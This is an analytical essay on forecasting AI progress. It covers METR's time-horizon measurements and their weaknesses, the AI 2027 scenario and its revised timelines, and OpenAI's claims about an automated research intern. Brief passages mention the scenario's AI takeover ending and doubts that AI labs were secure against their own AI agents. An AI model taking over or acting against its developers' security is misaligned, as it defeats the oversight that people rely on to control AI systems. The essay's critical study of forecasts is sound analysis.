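On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon of any model on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Opus 4.5 had the longest at the time, about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. Because growth might have sped up, she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

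METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.6 five weeks later. It put the horizon at about 12 hours in February, so one more doubling in the next ten months would be enough to reach Cotra's median. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on March 5, Cotra (2026) wrote that she no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail at half of 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because its interval was wide. But Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and it solved four of them reliably. Agents had also used very precise specifications to write a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

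In March she raised her guess to a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could still measure it. To reach that from 12 hours in February, the horizon would have to double about every 3.3 months. METR's November result of about a working week is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but she may have overcorrected.

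Cotra also doubts that the time horizon makes sense for very long tasks. A person debugging one failing test has to keep the whole problem in mind, while a software project that takes years of work usually consists of many smaller tasks that can be divided among people. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, a team of them might be able to make progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the smaller tasks. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might take two months.

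METR counts only tasks that can't be trivially split into shorter ones, so solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. This rule gets harder to apply as tasks get longer, and one of Cotra's colleagues has proposed instead measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take.

### Horizons at higher success rates

Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. The ratio of the two, about 10.3, must equal 4^(1/β), so β is about 0.6. The 50% horizon and β determine every other point on the curve. For example, the 99% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by 99^(1/β), which is 12 hours divided by about 2,260, or about 19 seconds.

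| Success rate | Horizon on Opus 4.6's fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds |

The 99% horizon is an extrapolation, and it is very sensitive to the 80% estimate and to the assumed shape of the curve. If the 80% horizon were two hours instead of 1 hour 10 minutes, the 99% horizon would be almost two minutes, six times as long. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, much like the constant error rate per step behind the formula p^N. In this model, a half-life of 12 hours would put the 99% horizon at about 10 minutes, but it would also put the 80% horizon at nearly four hours, more than three times METR's estimate. A half-life that matches METR's 80% estimate gives a 99%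 horizon of about three minutes.

METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The results would also depend heavily on faulty tasks. If one task in 100 has a broken scoring program, even a perfect agent cannot do better than 99%. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have followed very similar trends. Opus 4.6 is weak evidence against this, because its 80% horizon is ten times shorter than its 50% horizon, compared with 4 to 6 times shorter for the models in the 2025 paper.

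All three calculations put the 99% horizon at ten minutes or less. An agent that can do half of all 12-hour tasks may therefore still be too unreliable on much shorter tasks for someone who needs 99% success.

Agents are more consistent than their horizons suggest, because a 50% success rate can include many tasks that an agent always completes and many that it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result, compared with the about 60% they would expect if each attempt were an independent draw from the fitted curve.

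### Few long tasks and estimated human times

A few tasks can determine a model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company could raise its model's horizon by training it on such contests, even if the model got no better at other work. To address the shortage, METR more than doubled the number of long tasks in January. This narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, lowering its upper end from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But Opus 4.6 could already do most of the long tasks, and the upper end of its interval is 5.5 times the central estimate.

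The human times are also uncertain. Experts estimated 29% of them, and METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November set are estimates too. When METR does time people, it counts only those who succeed, so a task that most people failed can look shorter than it should.

These problems affect the horizons more than the doubling time. If every human time were twice as long, every horizon would double, but the slope of the line would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An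 error of that size would shift the date when models reach a given horizon by about four months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or by about eight months if it is seven.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to better engineers. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

The choice of people to time matters even more than the uncertainty in their times. When Kwa and colleagues timed work on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems than the staff who maintained it. AI agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times. At that ratio, a five-hour horizon corresponds to between 17 minutes and an hour of work for someone who already knows the project. METR accepts this and advises readers to think of a new employee or a freelancer,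 not an experienced member of staff.

### When longer tasks are not harder

Doubling a horizon is clear evidence of progress only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks by estimating each task's difficulty from how often the models solved it. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

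Their curve, which allows for the flat stretch, predicted success on tasks not used to fit it better than METR's approach on all 12 of their measures. The biggest corrections were to the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. METR's trend since 2023 starts in that range, with GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, so some of the rapid growth it shows may have been unusually easy to achieve. This does not explain the growth from 5 hours to a working week in 2026.

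*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. Measuring tasks by how long they take people was supposed to solve this by giving the scale a unit that people understand. Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that this mostly works for METR's software tasks. When they estimated the models' abilities directly and rescaled them, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons. But they see no reason to assume that the relationship will hold for much longer tasks, and in tests of video understanding, METR has already found little correlation between how long a task took people and how often AI succeeded.

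### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and a program that checks whether the agent succeeded. Real work often has neither, so an agent that does well on these tasks may do much worse in a job. Companies can also train models on this kind of task more easily, because a program can reward correct solutions. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, but those measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

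Kwa and colleagues tried to test this objection with their own tasks. They rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether resources are limited or the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier half of the tasks and the tidier half. This suggests that messiness delays progress but doesn't stop it. The evidence is limited, though, because even the messiest of these tasks had automatic scoring. METR later found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

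In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the gap is now enormous. He used figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their own employees had given to AI. At 80% success, he calculated horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer. He also found that the gap had grown since June.

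Naam's comparison supports the view that METR's horizons overstate what agents can do in everyday research, but the ratios are much less certain. Naam inferred the longer horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability, not from METR measurements. His estimate for the best model in September, 26.7 hours, is far above the 16 hours at which METR considers its old tasks unreliable. Some tasks that employees hand over may also be impossible. If a quarter of the tasks employees hand over were impossible, no model could succeed 80% of the time. METR removes confusing and broken tasks from its set, which makes the test fairer to the model but less representative of ordinary work.

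METR agrees that horizons do not carry over directly to jobs and expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Some kinds of work have longer horizons than METR's tasks. For easily tested software projects, Redwood Research estimated horizons about 20 times as long. METR measures AI's effect on real work separately, in trials with software developers and in a study inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

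The November update included tasks that require judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs. This directly tests automated research, since designing evaluations is a large part of METR's work. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR still rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The bar therefore seems to be lower than the standard a design must meet for METR to use it. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

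Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the Princeton study of agents' reliability, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Models also got better at this kind of work over a year, but two ratings on a verbal scale are not enough to calculate a doubling time. METR has only a few judgement tasks, and Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects that trends on hard-to-check work will remain difficult to establish.

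## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

The best-known forecast that extends METR's trend is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published on April 3, 2025. Its authors postponed their own predicted dates by years during 2025 but brought them forward in 2026, and by November they again expected an automated AI researcher in 2027.

### What the scenario predicted

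*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. In the scenario, AI agents spread by 2026, AI automates all coding in early 2027, and late that year AI systems improve their successors so quickly that an intelligence explosion follows. The story has two alternative endings, an AI takeover and what AI Futures Project's *Our first project* describes as "utopia (sort of)".

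The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches top human experts at nearly everything. Their medians were later, with 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and 2031 for Eli Lifland, according to the AI Futures Project. Readers had some reason to take 2027 as the forecast, because Kokotajlo was sometimes less careful in interviews. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) quotes him predicting agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so".

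### How the 2025 model worked

The model behind the scenario forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive. Under the definition in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a company with a superhuman coder could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers. Each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The definition covers running experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

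Their first method extends the time-horizon trend. It starts with the 15-minute horizon at 80% success that METR had measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and doubles it every 4.5 months. Nikola Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 working months, about ten doublings away. At a constant rate, that takes 45 months, until the end of 2028. Lifland thought it would need a horizon of ten years of work, because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones and the people it times are not top experts. That takes about 16 doublings, or just over six years.

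Both forecasters also gave a 40–45% probability to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On this curve, Jurkovic's target is 29 months away and Lifland's is 37. The shape of the curve therefore affects the forecast date more than the choice of target does, even though one target is 80 times longer than the other.

The second method estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. It then adds time for the differences between those tasks and real work at an AI company. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

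| What AI still has to learn after RE-Bench | Lifland's median (months) | FutureSearch's median (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Software projects that take people about a month | 18 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working from a vague request, without tests | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 2 |
| The company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
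| Anything the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 | 14.7 |

These figures are months of progress at the 2024 rate, and they total roughly 43 for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch. The two forecasts differ most on work without tests, which is also where agents do worst in METR's later results.

Both methods then shorten the estimated time until a superhuman coder arrives, because better AI tools speed up the research that produces the next ones. In the model, research speeds up gradually, from slightly above the 2024 rate to several times that rate when the superhuman coder arrives.

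With Lifland's numbers, the first method gave a median of 2027 and the second gave 2028. He distrusted both methods, so he chose 2030 as his own forecast. Jurkovic chose 2028, and the median of three FutureSearch forecasters was 2033.

### titotal's criticism and the reply

In June 2025, the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published the most detailed criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Titotal checked the model's code as well as the written explanation.

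The criticism was mainly of the faster curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less time, even an infinite number of doublings takes only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028, regardless of the starting horizon or the target. One reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026. Lifland and Jurkovic had not allowed for any uncertainty in the 10%.

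titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data. They matched the past about equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030, when the other had reached only a few months. Running the original model backwards gave another odd result. It implied that AI research in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, though Jurkovic himself thought AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%.

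Two further complaints concerned presentation. In the write-up, the forecasters fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but their code used dates they had chosen themselves. And a graph the team shared as the scenario's prediction did not come from the model.

Lifland replied briefly at the time, and the AI Futures Project published a full reply late in the year, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The most serious was a bug in calculating how much AI speeds up research. In an example from the corrected write-up, AI makes research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end. Halfway through, the factor should have been 1.87, but the code used 3.06. This bug alone made the forecast for a superhuman coder nine months too early. After corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson,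 and a few the team made on its own, the first method's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The team kept the accelerating curve and now thinks it should have given it more weight. METR defines horizons by how long tasks take people, so an AI system that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, and the trend must eventually bend upwards to reach it. This is a good answer to the objection that an infinite horizon is absurd, but it doesn't justify expecting one within 45 months. That figure follows from the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If each took only 5% less, the horizon would become infinite in 2032.

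The two sides also disagree about whether such a model should exist. titotal would not build a rival one, arguing that precise dates encourage overconfidence. Instead, titotal recommends plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replies that people have to guess anyway, for example when deciding whether to spend years at law school, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone.

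### Later dates in the winter of 2025–26

The team replaced the model on December 30, 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) splits the path to superintelligence into stages and puts more emphasis on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Three of its milestones recur in every later forecast:

- An automated coder (AC) can replace a company's entire coding staff.
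- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can fully automate AI research, with research taste equal to the best human's. A company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the world's best human ones.
- A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of intellectual work. This is what the authors mean by AGI.

With Lifland's median values and the accelerating curve, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. Little of that five-year delay came from events between the two forecasts. About two years came from lower estimates of how much AI tools speed up research before they fully automate coding, partly because the old model had left out diminishing returns. A year came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and another from including the computing power that experiments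 need in addition to people. The last year came from new parameter values, including about seven months because horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than expected.

The authors' AGI medians had already been moving later during 2025.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
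| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Newspapers overstated the winter change. Several compared the scenario's most likely year, 2027, with the new medians. Kokotajlo's own median had moved about two and a half years later, and Lifland's about three and a half.

### Earlier dates in 2026

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed the trend toward later dates, moving Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Based on METR's revised tasks and its results for new models, they now thought horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, that change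 alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

Choosing the required horizon was the weakest part of the method, because nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's programmers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

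The uplift method assumes that the speedup from AI, minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast with AI, that this gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder in about May 2028.

The starting value for uplift is uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 times in April 2026, while a METR study of developers found 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low. Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. But the AI Futures Project admits that its authors may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his values.

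Overall, the August dates were only slightly earlier than April's. Kokotajlo gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Brendan Halstead, who was publishing his first forecast with the team, gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030. In August the authors also began forecasting when these milestones would arrive if AI progressed as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it.

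### Grading the scenario against events

The team also compares the pace of events with the scenario's. A pace of 100% means a measure has changed as quickly as *AI 2027* predicted, and 50% means half as quickly. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and their median was 84%.

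AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software fixes, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. In the scenario, the leading company reached a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached it about four months later.

The grade for time horizons depends heavily on which version of the forecast is used for comparison. Horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the 2025 model that matched the scenario, but at only 66% of the pace in the faulty graph that the team had shared. That graph was the best-known picture of the forecast, and anyone who relied on it would have thought progress was well behind.

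*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, found that events were about a month behind the scenario after six months, or roughly 83% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026, the scenario's authors put the pace at 70–90%. Some of the rise since February came from dropping old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. They calculated that at a 75% pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

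AI 2027 was less accurate about politics than about technology. Its section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", described events well. But in the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes computing power in mid-2026, and its authors found no sign of this. They had also expected the leading company to be secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, but they doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI met that standard, since neither was secure against its own AI agents.

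### The update of November 10, 2026

Less than three months after the August forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all agreed in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately made AI development much slower. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration.

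*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI gives 0.72, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Treating the causes as factors that multiply gives 1.9^0.8, which also rounds to 1.7. The result is uncertain, because METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. With the same 80% share of the extra speed, AI's factor would then be anywhere from 1.24 to 2.6.

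Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 is a much larger effect than a labour uplift of 1.7, which only makes researchers more productive. They still have to wait for experiments to run, and AI does not give them more chips. In 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that a 50% gain in productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%.

This helps explain why the August model gave such a low probability to what METR reported. Kokotajlo estimated a coding uplift of about a factor of 2, and coding is only part of research. Even with his settings, the most aggressive of the three, fewer than 4% of simulations had AI speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates had influenced Kokotajlo's, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The authors considered changing both the model's parameters and its structure, but could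 not settle on an explanation.

They then estimated the date of SAR in several ways.

| Method | What it does | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Extends staff's own estimates of their speed-up exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Extends the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
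| Uplift per point of capability | Extends how much more each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Assumes that better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only simulations that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

The research-taste date depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its parameters. The two dates for uplift per point depend on whether AI was already speeding up research a year earlier. Most of the simple extrapolations leave out further acceleration as AI automates more of the research, so their dates would be too late if the trends are right. Staff may overestimate how much AI speeds up their work, which would make the labour-uplift date too early.

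The February date is the least convincing because it comes from the few simulations that matched a result the model had given a very low probability. The date moves later if the simulations must also match a second estimate, that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May. The agreement among the other methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on data from one company, Anthropic.

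Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to the pace of research is now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, they listed it among the measures furthest behind the scenario.

### Responsiveness or a weak method?

It was reasonable to revise the dates, because there was a great deal of new evidence. Horizons grew faster than expected in early 2026, and METR measured Anthropic's progress in more detail than anyone outside the company had before. Kokotajlo had also written in December 2025 that faster benchmark trends and better data on coding uplift would change his mind, so he did not invent these reasons afterwards. The revised dates also stayed within the original range. In April 2025, Lifland's 80% interval for the superhuman coder ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

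A less favorable reading of the revisions is that the model cannot fix a date to within a year, because its forecast shifts by years when the forecasters revise one uncertain mechanism. They write that improvements to the model changed their views more in 2025 than new evidence did. They were right to correct a nine-month bug and add diminishing returns, but those corrections were not evidence of how AI was progressing. The new model also assumed a smaller research speedup from AI tools, and less than a year later METR's report suggested that this had been a mistake.

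In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the November change but criticises its timing. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration for months, and asks whether forecasters should be so sensitive to a few points on one graph. He puts the probability of SAR in 2027 slightly below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

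The evidence supports the second reading for the winter changes and the first reading for most of the 2026 changes. The November jump is harder to judge. If METR's figure of 1.9 is about right, the authors were correct to abandon dates that rested on a much slower pace. But when an observation has less than a 4% chance under a model, the observation may be wrong rather than the model, and METR's 80% share was itself a guess. Mowshowitz's figure of just under 50% reflects this uncertainty better than "likely" does.

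The forecast will be difficult to score even at the end of 2027, because SAR, like Cotra's milestones, depends on what would happen if a company lost its human staff. Lifland and colleagues also want the whole industry to pause before anyone builds a SAR. If companies do pause, the forecast's condition will not be met, and the absence of a SAR will not count against it.

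## OpenAI's research intern and its 2028 target

In a livestream on October 28, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set two targets: AI that does research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met the first target.

### Targets without probabilities

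A reporter for The Information called Pachocki's dates a "very specific prediction". Altman described them as internal goals and wrote on X, "We may totally fail at this goal". Neither Altman nor Pachocki gave a probability, so the announcement can't be given a Brier score.

Pachocki measured progress by how long a task would take people, as METR's time horizon does. He said models could already handle tasks of about five hours and could match the best people in contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. METR estimated at the time that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people a little over two hours. Pachocki said the 2028 system could deliver larger research projects on its own.

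### The claim of September 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 6, 2026) defines a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks" while people direct it. Some of those tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Most of the evidence concerned how much OpenAI's staff used agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, which is roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked.

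Kahn (2026) described this in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* as more than three days of research output for each human day. But Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that running time does not measure output. An agent that spends all night repeating a failed approach adds as many hours as one that solves the problem.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' text output by type of work. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August agents were doing more of every type of work, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the output. Researchers asked one another for help less often. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them.

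Success rates generally rose between January and July on tasks of several lengths. But over six months, someone still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention could be anything from a brief clarification to rescuing an agent that had gone badly wrong.

### Was the definition fixed first?

By March 2026, six months before the deadline, OpenAI had publicly said that its planned "autonomous AI research intern" would be able to handle tasks of a few days (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). How much human help the intern would have was less settled.

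| Date | Description of the intern |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI that does research at the level of an intern |
| March 2026 | An autonomous intern for tasks that take a person a few days |
| September 2026 | A system for well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days |

The September wording is a fair reading of the original goal, since human interns also work under direction, but it is much easier to satisfy than the March wording. None of the three descriptions includes a success rate or a number of tasks. A system that occasionally finished a three-day task with help would satisfy a literal reading of the last one.

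Gear Live (2026) noted that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade itself. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researcher Says GPT-5.6 is Better at AI Research* that in July Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, had already rated GPT-5.6 above most human interns at AI research. A stronger test would give interns and agents the same projects and have outsiders judge the results without knowing who produced them.

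Some outside evidence supports the claim. METR found in November that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing just before its September announcement, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's software tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, so they are well defined in OpenAI's sense. OpenAI therefore probably met its September definition. There is much weaker evidence for an autonomous intern that works on the tasks researchers actually hand over.

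### What agents finished without help

The sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), came out on November 18. Its main result was that agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also gives the rates for tasks of four to eight hours.

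The last two rows of the table are rough estimates of time horizons on OpenAI's own work. They come from fitting METR's curve to each month's two success rates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
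| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents became much more likely to complete long tasks but hardly more dependable on short ones. Two success rates for each month are too few to determine a curve, and the 80% horizons lie well outside the range OpenAI measured. Still, the October figure is fairly close to the one Naam calculated from OpenAI's data.

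The October curve also gives about a 17% chance of finishing a three-day task unaided. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, because OpenAI's definition allows human direction, but few managers would call an intern with that success rate autonomous. METR's horizon of about a working week is roughly 18 times as long as these figures imply, partly because METR's tasks are tidier.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed on 75% of complex tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. An agent monitoring a training run can look for known warning signs. Much of the gap is probably because inference code has to be fast as well as correct and work with a large existing system.

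A 46% success rate can still save time if the results are quick to check. On a three-hour task, checking must take less than 83 minutes (46% of 180) to save time on average. At the 25% success rate for inference code, it must take less than 45 minutes.

### What researchers think of their agents

By October, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day, four times the August figure, and Udinmwen reports spending of up to $23,000. Over a year of 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 at list prices, though OpenAI presumably pays less to run its own models. Average running time rose less, to 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, so some of the extra spending may have come from switching to more expensive models.

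In interviews summarised by The Rundown AI, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". When asked about ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay better than the agents at coming up with ideas.

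In a survey of 101 people, OpenAI also found that the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, each person with agents does the work of about 1.7. The trade was hypothetical, so respondents were guessing, and a team would presumably give up its least productive members first. Three months is also too short to notice the loss of people who train new staff or start projects that take years.

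### How OpenAI counts a success

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify researchers' sessions. This classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and looked for evidence of whether the agent in the session had succeeded, such as what happened to the work afterwards. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Its chart of success over time also left out points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

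Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the success rate a lot. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, the classifier can determine the outcome of 60, and half of those succeed. The published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The true rate is probably below 50%, because tasks without a clear outcome are more likely to involve judgement, where agents do worse. OpenAI didn't say in the main text how many tasks it had excluded.

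The average success rate can also rise because people delegate different tasks, even if the agents haven't improved. At the November success rates, if researchers delegated only monitoring and inference code, agents would succeed 30% of the time with monitoring at 10% of the tasks and 47% of the time with monitoring at 40%. Researchers delegate many other kinds of task, but monitoring was one of the categories that had grown by August.

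OpenAI acknowledged in November that its mix of tasks had changed. The change could also have hidden some progress. Researchers who trust their agents more will give them harder work, and two tasks that each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty. Rerunning a fixed set of old requests with each new model would distinguish improvements in the agents from improvements in how researchers delegate. Researchers could choose the requests at random, including some that had failed, and the same people could judge every model's results.

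Other companies measure different things, so their figures don't resolve the question. Anthropic, for example, measures the share of its research work that Claude leads under human supervision.

Naam thinks OpenAI has nevertheless set the standard for openness about automated research. Its critics could calculate such short horizons only because the company had published data that made its agents look unreliable.

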